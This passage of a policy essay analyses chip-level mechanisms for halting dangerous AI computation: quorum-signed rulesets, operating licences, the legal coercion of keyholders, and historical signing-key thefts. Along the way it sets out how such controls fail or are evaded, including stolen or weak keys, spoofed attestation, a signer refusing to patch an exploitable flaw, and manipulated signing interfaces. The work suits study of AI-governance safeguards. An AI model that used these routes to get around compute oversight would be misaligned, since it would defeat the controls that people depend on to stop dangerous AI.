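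| Method | Who must agree | When the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a ruleset that bans the computation | All three approvers | When owners install it, or when the old version expires |
| Sign neither an update nor an extension | Any two approvers | When the current version expires |
| Refuse operating licences, if one approver's licence is enough | All three approvers | When the last licence runs out |

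Two approvers could therefore stop everyone's chips by doing nothing, although it takes all three to ban a single training method. Neither way of using updates would work within hours if an owner resisted, because the old firmware might remain valid for weeks. Shorter firmware lifetimes would speed up a halt but leave less time to settle a disagreement before the chips locked down.

### Dalrymple's criteria

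A much faster version appears in the requirements that Dalrymple (2025), in his talk *flexHEG*, set out. David Dalrymple, a co-author of the 2024 report, suggested that the authorities should be able to change the policies on chips about every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI catastrophe. His other criteria limit what they could do with that speed:

- The owner can trust that the mechanism will never spy on the data or alter it, whatever firmware comes later.
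- The mechanism works in an isolated data center, where signed rules can come in but no data can go out.
- The authority can block certain computations even if a foreign government secretly helps the owner to resist. A physical attack leaves the chip useless.
- The mechanism restricts computing only under policies that the authority has disclosed. The policies may use some confidential test data, but there is no secret lever for shutting down a user.

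These criteria would allow an emergency halt if the authority had published the policy for it. A government couldn't quietly add a switch for one customer, which is one thing foreign buyers fear.

Dalrymple didn't say what a chip should do if no new ruleset arrived. If the chip kept running, an owner could avoid a halt by unplugging the receiver. If it stopped after ten minutes, a brief fault in the broadcast could halt every chip. Approving 144 rulesets a day would also force the signers to automate most of the signing.

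He also wants "a quorum to change the quorum". Two allied governments could start a system that required both their signatures, then sign an update that changed the rule to three of five and added three more countries. Chips that installed the update would no longer accept signatures from the first two governments alone, whereas former holders of a threshold key can go on signing together. But a chip without the update would still accept the original two signatures.

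One country could even start alone and share control later, without making new hardware. This would make the scheme much easier to launch because nobody would have to wait for a treaty, but the founder might never share control. Under Dalrymple's proposal, updates could permanently rule out some future policies. For example, a founder could promise never to restrict small clusters, and the chips would enforce that promise. The promise would also prevent a later quorum from stopping a danger that arose in a small cluster.

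### Licences and the abuse of power

Aarne and Petrie contrast rulesets, which apply the same limits to everyone, with discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular users more or less as it likes. An operating licence is the clearest example of discretionary enforcement, because whoever signs it can refuse one company and approve its competitor. A region lock gives less discretion. The chip works only if it can confirm that it is close enough to a trusted server, so the server's owner can exclude a place but can't single out one device there.

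Discretion is useful in cases that are hard to write rules for. Suppose a government reports that 5,000 accelerators have gone missing, and its rivals suspect that it moved them to a secret data center. If the chips needed licences to run, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences for the missing chips. An honest government would lose nothing by this, since its chips were already gone.

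To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a user's chips running, so the chips would stop only if all of those states refused. Ansari attributes a stricter rule to flexHEG's designers, in which all or most governments would have to approve a licence. Aarne and Petrie's rule gives buyers more protection against coercion, but a single sympathetic government could keep a dangerous cluster running, and a thief would need only one state's key.

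They also want governments to limit any agreement to genuine threats to international security, write protections into national law and keep enforcement out of people's personal devices. The same governments that held the keys would have to keep these promises. The technical limits are stronger because a chip that accepts only jointly signed rules doesn't rely on each signer's good faith.

Aarne and Petrie add that if governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology, they will impose some form of control anyway, and flexHEG could make that control more private and less one-sided. This is a reason to prefer shared control to control by one country, but it won't persuade opponents of any halt key, such as Nvidia.

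### Treaty plans that leave out the keys

Proposals for an international pause tend to cover inspections in more detail than signatures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that draws on treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. An international body or a group of trusted governments would set limits on training, certify the hardware that enforced them and oversee firmware updates. The regulator or treaty body that issued operating licences could refuse one if, for example, a chip had been moved to a prohibited country.

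The licensing plan warns of forged licences and calls for "secure key management", but it doesn't specify who would hold the keys or how many parties must agree to refuse a licence. If a national regulator held the licence key, one country would again control the switch. The plan discusses shared control over trained models, which the hardware could keep encrypted until several parties jointly approved their release, but it doesn't apply the same idea to halting chips.

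When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the treaty's members could respond only with pressure and sanctions. A hardware halt might give governments more control, because a country that left a chip agreement would still have chips that needed other governments' signatures. The country could escape this control by making its own accelerators, but Aarne and Petrie expect that to take long enough for the others to react.

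*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares the measures that governments would need for a coordinated halt. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They list "chip kill-switches" among the controls for data centers, a group they rate as facing no technological hurdles, but they give controls built into the chips their lowest rating for readiness. The paper doesn't explain how the kill switches would work, who would hold any keys or who could order a halt.

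In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly simple to shut down an AI system that is confined to data centers. For one that has spread to personal computers, they suggest research into measures such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid or using electromagnetic weapons, but they doubt whether any of this would work. Here they also don't discuss which government could take such a step in another's territory.

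One plan needs no signing keys. Governments would stop making new AI chips, and rivals could check compliance by satellite or by monitoring the factories' electricity use. But existing chips would keep running, so the plan would slow the growth of AI without stopping a system that was already dangerous.

### Would rivals agree, and would the agreement hold?

Rival governments may never accept shared control, especially if one of them expects to win a race to advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two powers. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side and winning the race is worth *U*. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that harms both. If *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first side to break the agreement would otherwise win, neither gains by breaking it as long as

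U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

They set *U* to 1.5 and *p* to 10%. With these values, the agreement holds unless a side thinks its chance of winning is above about 74%. A leader that put its chance at 80% would still do better to cooperate if it thought a race had more than about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If winning is worth 2, the 74% threshold falls to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, although the model treats the two alike. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 61%. The model therefore shows that an agreement could make sense for governments that already fear a race, but it can't show that they fear one enough.

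Even under a signed agreement, one approver could find a software flaw that frees its chips from the ruleset, then refuse to sign the update that would repair it, while its rivals' chips remained bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to major states. They suspect that an agreement with no hardware halt, in which chips only prove what they have been doing, would be more stable, provided it could address the risks, because each side could respond as soon as the other cheated.

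The members might also collude against a country, whether or not it has a vote. A supermajority could target another member, and three approvers acting by consensus could stop chips in Brazil or India without asking either country. Giving smaller states a joint seat would help only if they voted together. A baseline ruleset would protect ordinary users in those countries, but not their national AI laboratories.

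That protection is also dangerous, because chips that fall back on the baseline never stop completely. Suppose a data center has 100,000 accelerators and the baseline permits any computation in clusters of 64. After the firmware expired, the owner could still run about 1,560 separate clusters. The limit might prevent the training of a large new model, but thousands of copies of an existing model could keep running, and those copies might be the cause of the emergency.

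Aarne and Petrie would match the permitted cluster size to what malicious users could obtain anyway, for instance with gaming chips. That works for a small group with a few dozen chips, but not for a large data center, where the total number of chips matters as well as the size of each cluster. The approvers could allow only models they had judged safe, but if those permissions were irrevocable, they couldn't correct a mistake.

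## Can a state force a keyholder to sign?

A court or ministry in any country where a keyholder lives or does business may order them to sign, or forbid it. Plans for shared keys assume instead that each keyholder is free to sign or refuse. No court has ruled on a signature that stops AI chips. The nearest case is a 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple over whether Apple had to sign software for one iPhone.

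### The signature the FBI wanted

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI seized an iPhone 5C that belonged to Farook's employer, the county health department. The FBI had a search warrant and the county's consent, but not the passcode.

The passcode was a number, so a computer could have tried every possibility if Apple's software had allowed it. But the phone imposed delays of up to an hour after repeated wrong guesses, and after ten it might destroy the material it needed to decrypt its files. The FBI couldn't move the guessing to a faster machine, because decryption also required a secret number fused into the phone. According to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016),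 iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so the FBI couldn't load a version without the delays and the ten-guess limit. Nvidia's data-center GPUs check their firmware in much the same way.

Prosecutors applied for a court order on 16 February 2016. Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge (a federal judge who handles warrants and other preliminary matters), signed it the same day. Under the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), Apple had to help the FBI in three ways:

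1. Disable the function that erased the phone after ten wrong guesses.
2. Let the FBI send guesses electronically instead of typing them.
3. Remove any delay that the software added between guesses.

Pym suggested that Apple supply a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple would write the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone at one of its own sites while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. Pym let Apple propose another method and gave it five business days to object.

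### The telephone company test

Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The orders must also fit the "usages and principles of law". The main precedent was *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling wanted to install a pen register, which records the numbers someone dials, and the telephone company wouldn't provide all the help they needed. The Supreme Court upheld an order that made it do so. Lawyers on both sides of the Apple case argued over three questions that come from that decision:

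- How close is the company to the matter? Suspects were using the telephone company's own lines.
- How heavy is the burden? The company already used pen registers in its business, and the order provided for payment.
- Is the company's help necessary? The agents had no other practical way to do the surveillance.

In the US Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected to the iPhone at issue because only Apple could sign software for it. They cited Apple's estimate that the work would take six to ten of its more than 100,000 employees two to four weeks, and the government offered to pay. They also disputed that programming was an unprecedented burden, citing a 1980 federal appeals court decision that upheld an order requiring Mountain Bell, a telephone company, to program twelve computers to trace calls.

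Apple (2016) replied that Mountain Bell's technicians had used a tracing function the phone company already had. The FBI wanted Apple to design, test and sign an operating system that didn't exist and that Apple considered too dangerous to create. Apple also denied that the burden would be limited to one phone. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, said adapting the software to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases. Apple was already facing other demands under the Act, as its lawyer Marc Zwillinger (2016) had told a judge in Brooklyn.

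Apple also argued that a court would be making law if it granted a power that Congress had discussed and declined to give. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to make their networks accessible for wiretaps, but it exempts information services and limits what the government can demand of equipment makers. The Obama administration had considered asking Congress to extend the law but dropped the idea. Prosecutors answered that failed or abandoned legislation proves little, because members of Congress may have thought existing law was enough.

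Apple also called the order compelled speech. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), the company argued that having to write code against its principles would violate the First and Fifth Amendments. The government argued that adding working code to a commercial product affected speech only incidentally.

Prosecutors said in a footnote that the FBI could modify the phone's software itself if it had Apple's source code and "private electronic signature". They wrote that they hadn't demanded these because they thought Apple would like that even less than what they had asked for. Apple called the possibility catastrophic for security.

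In 2013 a court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to surrender the private key that protected its traffic. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key as a printout in tiny type. The judge then fined the company $5,000 a day until it produced a usable copy, and within days Levison handed over the key and shut the service. An appeals court upheld the sanctions in 2014, mainly because Lavabit hadn't raised its legal objections in time. The case shows that a court can quickly extract a key from a small company, but the appeals court didn't settle whether the law allows it. Anyone who obtained a firmware or halt key this way could keep signing without the keyholder.

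### Why neither side won

Pym never ruled on these arguments. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later the government reported that it had read the data without Apple's help, and on 29 March Pym vacated her order, according to Choi (2017).

A second judge had meanwhile ruled for Apple in a case about a drug suspect's phone. Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, found that the government had not shown that the Act allowed such an order. He thought that forcing Apple to work for the government against its will didn't fit the usages and principles of law, according to *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), a summary by ZwillGen, a law firm that represented Apple. His ruling went further than Apple's argument in California,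 because Apple could already get into this phone, which ran an older operating system.

The government asked a higher-ranking judge in Brooklyn to reconsider. In April someone supplied the passcode, and she denied the request as moot (Parker, 2018, *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*). A magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court considered either case. A keyholder who refused to sign a halt order could cite Orenstein, and the government could cite Mountain Bell, but neither would have a binding decision on compelled signatures.

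### From an iPhone to a fleet of chips

Apple's argument about burden would help a chipmaker more than the holder of a dedicated halt key. Nvidia has no halt feature today, so an order to stop its GPUs would require it to write, test and sign firmware that disables its own products. A body that already held a halt key would only have to sign a short message. Apple said earlier orders to unlock phones differed from its case because they had used existing means, and a finished halt mechanism would also be an existing means. The keyholder would need a judge who agreed with Orenstein that even existing means weren't enough to justify an order.

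On the other hand, a fleet-wide halt would do far more damage than unlocking one phone. The iPhone's user was dead and its owner had consented, whereas a message that stopped every accelerator of one model would hurt thousands of customers whom nobody suspected of anything. Judges would find it easier to approve an order that named the serial numbers in one cluster. Limiting each signature to a named chip and a fixed period would also weaken Apple's objection that criminals could reuse what the government wanted it to create. Anyone who copied a stop message without those limits could use it to halt chips.

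The All Writs Act lets a court issue orders in support of a case it already has, and Pym's order supported a search warrant. Stopping a chip doesn't collect evidence, so prosecutors would need a different kind of case, such as a seizure of equipment used in a crime or a civil suit for an injunction. A partial precedent dates from 2011, when a federal court in Connecticut allowed the government to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program criminals had installed on many computers to steal financial information. The substitute servers sent infected machines a command that stopped the program. The computers' owners didn't want that program, whereas a chip halt would stop the owners' own work.

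A government that could find the chips would struggle to prove that compelling a keyholder was necessary, because police could have the power cut. Necessity would be easier to prove if the government didn't know where the chips were. In that case, an order to withhold operating licences would work better than an order to sign a stop message.

A keyholder might have a stronger free-speech argument than Apple did. If the keyholders of an international body have agreed that their signature certifies that the members voted for a halt, a government that forced them to sign without a vote would be making them certify something false. A judge might still decide that signing a message only a machine reads is a technical act rather than speech, as the government argued about Apple's code.

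If Congress passed a law that created a halt mechanism and named the people entitled to approve its use, a court couldn't easily use the All Writs Act to override their decision. The Supreme Court has said that the Act doesn't let judges invent orders just because the procedure in a statute is inconvenient. Keyholders wouldn't have this protection if Congress required a halt feature but didn't say who must sign.

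The Apple case suggests that a court may be too slow in an emergency. Prosecutors got their order on the day they applied, but the hearing on Apple's objections was scheduled for 35 days later, and Apple still hadn't complied when Pym vacated the order a week after that date. A judge could move faster if officials said lives were at risk, and heavy daily fines might persuade a company to sign first and appeal later. But a keyholder who believed the halt itself would kill people, for instance by stopping hospital systems, might accept the fines.

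### Signing, withholding and continuing to sign

A government could demand three different things of a keyholder, and how many keyholders it must control depends on the demand. The table is for a scheme in which five of seven keyholders must sign.

| Demand | What each keyholder must do | Keyholders the state must control | If they defy the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a stop message | Act once | 5 | The chips keep running |
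| Withhold operating licences | Stop signing | 3 | The chips keep running |
| Keep issuing licences despite a halt | Sign every batch | 5 | The chips stop when their licences run out |

Courts often order people not to do something, and an order to withhold licences would not force the keyholder to write new software or make a statement. The state could enforce it by seizing or unplugging the signing devices. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was also a prohibition, and the company complied within hours.

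If three of the seven keyholders were in the United States, an American judge could halt the chips in every country that used the scheme by ordering those three to withhold licences. A state would find it harder to force a stop message, because each keyholder it needed might refuse to sign.

Governments may also want to force keyholders to keep signing licences during a halt. Suppose several countries vote to halt a class of AI training, but one decides that its own laboratories must go on because a rival might cheat. It could order its keyholders to sign new licences and keep the order secret. If the scheme accepted a licence from any one country, as Aarne and Petrie suggest to protect buyers from coercion, that country could act alone. An order to keep signing would be harder to sustain than a single demand, because the keyholders could resist at every renewal, but officials could avoid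 this by seizing the signing device and running it themselves.

### Britain's notices to Apple

The British government can make such demands in secret. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can serve a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal* explains that the minister must first consult the company and find the notice necessary and proportionate, and that a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The company generally can't tell anyone that it has received a notice.

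In late 2024 the Home Office reportedly served a notice on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys Apple does not hold. Apple could not read those backups for the police, but a notice is meant to make a company create the ability it lacks. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and it has since told existing users there that they will have to turn it off.

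The first notice covered customers anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Britain withdrew it after American objections, and the tribunal dismissed Apple's first case. The Home Office then reportedly issued a new notice limited to British users, and Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. In November the tribunal rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. The notice remains in force, and the tribunal expects a final hearing in 2027, as TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reports.

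A technical capability notice probably couldn't require a chip halt, because the law concerns access to communications and data. Apple's case is still a warning to keyholders, because the government treated the company's inability to help as a problem for the company to fix. Apple could withdraw a feature in one country and leave its phones working, but a body that licensed chips couldn't escape an order by shutting down, because every chip that depended on it would stop.

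Apple also had the American government's support. A keyholder in a small country might have no ally strong enough to make the British or American government reconsider, and if it had to keep an order secret, it couldn't ask for help.

### Assistance laws and personal threats

Other governments claim broader powers. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. A Chinese keyholder would find it hard to refuse a demand under this law, and foreigners couldn't easily find out about the demand. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 allows officials to require technical help from a wide range of technology companies. They can't require a company to build in a "systemic weakness", but signing a valid stop message might not count as building one.

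Russia's dispute with the messaging service Telegram shows what can happen when the keyholder is abroad. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded the means to decrypt users' messages, and Telegram refused. A Moscow court fined the company 800,000 roubles, about $14,000, and in April 2018 another ordered internet providers to block the service. Telegram kept operating despite the block, which Russia lifted in 2020. Keeping its keys and staff outside Russia let Telegram refuse the demand, although the state could still try to punish its users.

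A state can threaten one person to make colleagues in another country act, so the person it threatens doesn't need to hold a signing key. In September 2021 Russian agents went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to remove an opposition voting app or go to prison, the Washington Post reported in March 2022. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents found her there, and Google removed the app within hours.

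Criminals also coerce keyholders. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. They cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. Police freed him the next day. A kidnapper who wanted a signature on a stop message would be under less time pressure than one who wanted money, because police would have no payment to trace.

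### Four defences and where they fail

Spreading the key shares across countries is the most useful protection against a single court. With 4-of-7 signing, the designers could allow at most three keyholders per country. No single country's courts could then force or block a signature, since either would take four keyholders. With 5-of-7 signing, the limit would have to be two, because three refusals block a signature.

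Placing keyholders in different countries fails as a protection if allied governments act together, or if the keyholders answer to one parent company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. That law covers data, not signatures, but government lawyers could make a similar argument about a key share in a subsidiary's safe in Dublin. The location of the shares also doesn't matter if a government can bypass them. If Nvidia alone could sign firmware that removed the licence check, a government could order it to do so without needing any of the seven keyholders.

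Designers can also require more than one person to sign. A kidnapper would then have to hold several keyholders, or use one to frighten the others into signing. This does little against a court, which can order every keyholder in its territory to cooperate at once. American judges generally don't punish people for failing to do something impossible, but that wouldn't excuse someone who destroyed a key share after receiving an order.

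Individual keyholders would also have few special protections. In the iPhone case, prosecutors cited an 1807 ruling in which Chief Justice John Marshall held that Aaron Burr's clerk could be forced to decipher a letter, as long as doing so didn't incriminate him. Fortune (2016) reported that some Apple engineers considered refusing the work or resigning. That threat had some force because Apple needed a few specialists to write the software. But anyone with the right smart card and PIN can operate a signing device, so an employer could replace a keyholder who resigned.

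A public log could expose secret coercion. Designers could build chips that accept a stop message or licence only with proof that it is in the log. A government could still force the keyholders to sign, but foreign partners could see the unexplained entry and protest, and perhaps stop the next one. Without a log, they might wait a long time for confirmation of the coercion. The Home Office, for example, refused to confirm or deny its notice to Apple for 21 months after newspapers reported it.

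A log, however, shows only that keyholders signed, not whether they did so willingly. If the state forces them to withhold licences, there is no signature to record. An isolated chip can't check the live log and must trust a signed proof from the log's operators, whom the same government may also be able to coerce. If a stop message is sent within minutes, publication would come too late to prevent the halt.

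The last defence is a duress procedure, such as a second PIN that a keyholder enters under threat. It can't safely produce a fake signature, because anyone with the public key can check the result almost instantly. A better version would produce a real share of the signature and silently alert the other keyholders, who would then refuse to add theirs. This would work only if several keyholders were free, awake and willing to refuse. If the machines signed licences automatically, the coerced keyholder might never enter a PIN, so the alert would not be triggered.

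A duress PIN also sends the same alert whether a kidnapper or a judge is forcing the keyholder to sign. A keyholder who used it against a lawful order could face contempt charges, and a keyholder who feared prosecution might not use it against an unlawful order. The other keyholders would have to find out if the coercion was lawful before deciding whether to sign. They could require a waiting period after every alert, but anyone able to trigger a false alert could then delay a genuine halt.

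## Can the keys be kept from thieves?

A thief with a copy of the key can sign alone, whereas a court or a kidnapper needs a keyholder to cooperate. Months may pass before anyone notices the theft. No halt key exists yet, so the evidence comes from keys that protect computers, email and cryptocurrency. Thieves have stolen many of these from companies, and some devices will keep accepting a stolen key until their owners scrap them.

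### Stolen certificates

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, carried drivers (software that connects Windows to hardware) with genuine signatures from the Taiwanese chip companies Realtek and JMicron. A Belarusian security firm found the worm in June 2010. In July the certificate company VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate, almost six months after someone had used it to sign a Stuxnet driver. Within days researchers found a driver with JMicron's signature, and VeriSign revoked that certificate too. Both companies had offices in the same science park, so some investigators suspected a burglary, but nobody has shown how the thieves got the keys. Revocation would have done little to protect isolated computers like those at the Iranian plant, which couldn't download the notice.

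In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia and published two of its code-signing certificates. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Malware with Nvidia's signature appeared within days. Administrators could restrict which Nvidia drivers their computers accepted, but banning the certificates would also have blocked genuine older drivers. Nobody has reported that the thieves got the key that signs GPU firmware.

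Lapsus$ also demanded that Nvidia remove Lite Hash Rate, a feature that slowed cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Thieves have therefore already targeted a limit on what chips may compute, even though it cost users only some mining income. A year earlier, Nvidia had accidentally lifted the limit on one model by releasing a development driver that lacked it.

### Keys that computers can't forget

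MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, lost keys that matter more for a halt. In March 2023 an extortion group claimed to have taken 1.5 terabytes of its data and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. The group later published the files. They included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166, according to Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), an analysis by a firmware security company. (Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* gave the second figure as 116.)

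Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before it runs, much as Petrie's security blocks would check a licence. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public key into fuses in the chipset, and nobody can change it afterwards. Anyone with the leaked key can sign altered firmware that these computers accept as genuine. Binarly found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the firmware on MSI's website, but it warned that withdrawing such a key can take years or be impossible by design. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) explained in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that current devices were still vulnerable to years-old leaks because the fingerprint is fused into the hardware.

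Companies have also exposed such keys themselves. In March 2025 a researcher told Binarly that Clevo, another Taiwanese computer maker, had left Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package. Matrosov and Pagani report that manufacturers store private keys unencrypted or protect them with easily guessed passwords.

In 2024 Binarly found that many computer makers had sold machines with test versions of the platform key, a fault it named PKfail. The platform key determines which other keys a computer's Secure Boot system trusts. AMI, which supplies firmware to computer makers, labelled its test keys "DO NOT TRUST", and the makers were supposed to replace them before selling their machines. Binarly searched 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found test keys or other non-production keys in 10% of them. One test key appeared in 364 products from seven companies. A private test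 key was also on the code-sharing site GitHub for several months in 2023.

A manufacturer can replace a platform key, but not a fused key, with a firmware update. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no vulnerable firmware in 2025, but a computer keeps the bad key if its owner never installs the update.

### The Microsoft key

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of the company's signing keys to forge login tokens, which tell a mail server who a user is. The group, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts.

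Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large cloud outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checking software let it open business and government mailboxes too.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because its staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June but did not recognise the forged signatures until 26 June.

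Microsoft examined 46 explanations for the theft, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails. It had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and it took six months to correct the statement. By the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key. A company that doesn't know how its key was stolen can't be sure that a replacement is any safer.

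### Two cases from October 2026

A signing key should be a random number, of about 116 digits in this case. eMudhra, an Indian company that issues website certificates, had created eight keys with the values 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since April 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A researcher known as Wayne proved it by signing "We have a problem here" with each one. Chrome and Mozilla blocked the certificates within about three hours, but other software will take much longer. If a chipmaker had hardwired the matching public keys into its accelerators, it would have had to write off 18 months of production or trust those chips anyway.

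An attacker who stole customer records from Keystone, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, also got the key the company uses to verify that a device is genuine. Keystone said it would destroy almost 19,000 unshipped devices and use a new key in future ones, according to Protos' *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak*.

How well the owner of a lost key could recover depended mostly on where the checking took place:

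| Key | How the loss came to light | How long the key was usable | Remedy for systems already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtek and JMicron (Stuxnet) | Researchers examined the worm | Almost six months for Realtek's | Revocation, if the computer could download it |
| Nvidia certificates | The thieves published them | Years past their expiry dates | Policies that also risked blocking genuine drivers |
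| MSI Boot Guard | The thieves published the keys | Still usable on affected computers | None for the fused key |
| PKfail test keys | Binarly noticed one while checking firmware | Since 2012 in the oldest products | Firmware update |
| Microsoft token key | A customer noticed odd mailbox access | About six weeks of known use | Microsoft changed its own servers |
| eMudhra | A researcher signed a message with each key | 18 months | Hours for browsers, longer elsewhere |

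Microsoft could fix its servers without asking anyone, and browser makers can update most of their users' software overnight. AI chips with a hardwired public key for checking halt orders would be in the same position as MSI's computers, whose hardwired key can't be replaced after the matching private key is stolen.

### Keys inside the hardware

Accelerators and processors hold their own secret keys, which they use to sign attestation reports. In October 2025, researchers from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing, the hardware protection meant to keep a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. They recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. The attack requires physical access to the server (SecurityWeek) and equipment that costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

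An attacker with such a key can make a server appear to have protections that it doesn't. The researchers didn't extract the keys from Nvidia's GPUs, but they ran GPU work outside the protected environment while it still passed Nvidia's attestation. A regulator who relied on attestation to confirm that a cluster was obeying a rule could receive a false report with a valid signature.

The manufacturers don't plan to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says these attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that the company won't issue a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same view of scope. Excluding physical attacks is defensible when a cloud company guards the building where its chips run, but a smuggler controls both the building and the chip.

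Extracting the key from a chip doesn't compromise Petrie's main design, because the chip holds only a public key. His variants with shared secrets lack this protection, so he recommends giving every block a different secret, which would force an attacker to extract thousands per chip. The flexHEG processor would also hold secrets, and only its sealed enclosure would protect them.

### When the quorum signs for the thief

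Splitting each key among several holders would have helped MSI, because thieves took many keys from that one company. But two cryptocurrency thefts show how a quorum can still fail.

**Ronin** is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge moves cryptocurrency to and from another blockchain, and withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation of players, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

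In March 2022 an attacker broke into Sky Mavis, took its four keys and used the forgotten permission to get the fifth signature. The attacker stole almost $620 million from the bridge, and the US Treasury held North Korea's Lazarus Group responsible, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*. Sky Mavis learned of the theft six days later, when a user couldn't make a withdrawal.

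The attacker got past the five-keyholder requirement by defeating one company. If the keyholders had been independent, as in the earlier calculation, his chance of defeating five would have been tiny. Halt keyholders would face a similar temptation to delegate, because when some are hard to reach, the others will want someone to sign for them. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. The same threshold for a stop message would let any two keyholders block a halt.

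In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any signer's key. Several people had to approve any transfer from the exchange's offline wallet, and they did so through a web page run by Safe, a wallet software company. The thieves had altered that page to show the signers a routine transfer while sending their signing devices an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The devices displayed this instruction as a code that most people couldn't interpret, and the signers approved it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

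More signers wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same false page. Someone who wanted a false halt could similarly show a treaty body's keyholders a message to stop 500 smuggled chips, while sending their devices one to stop every chip of that model.

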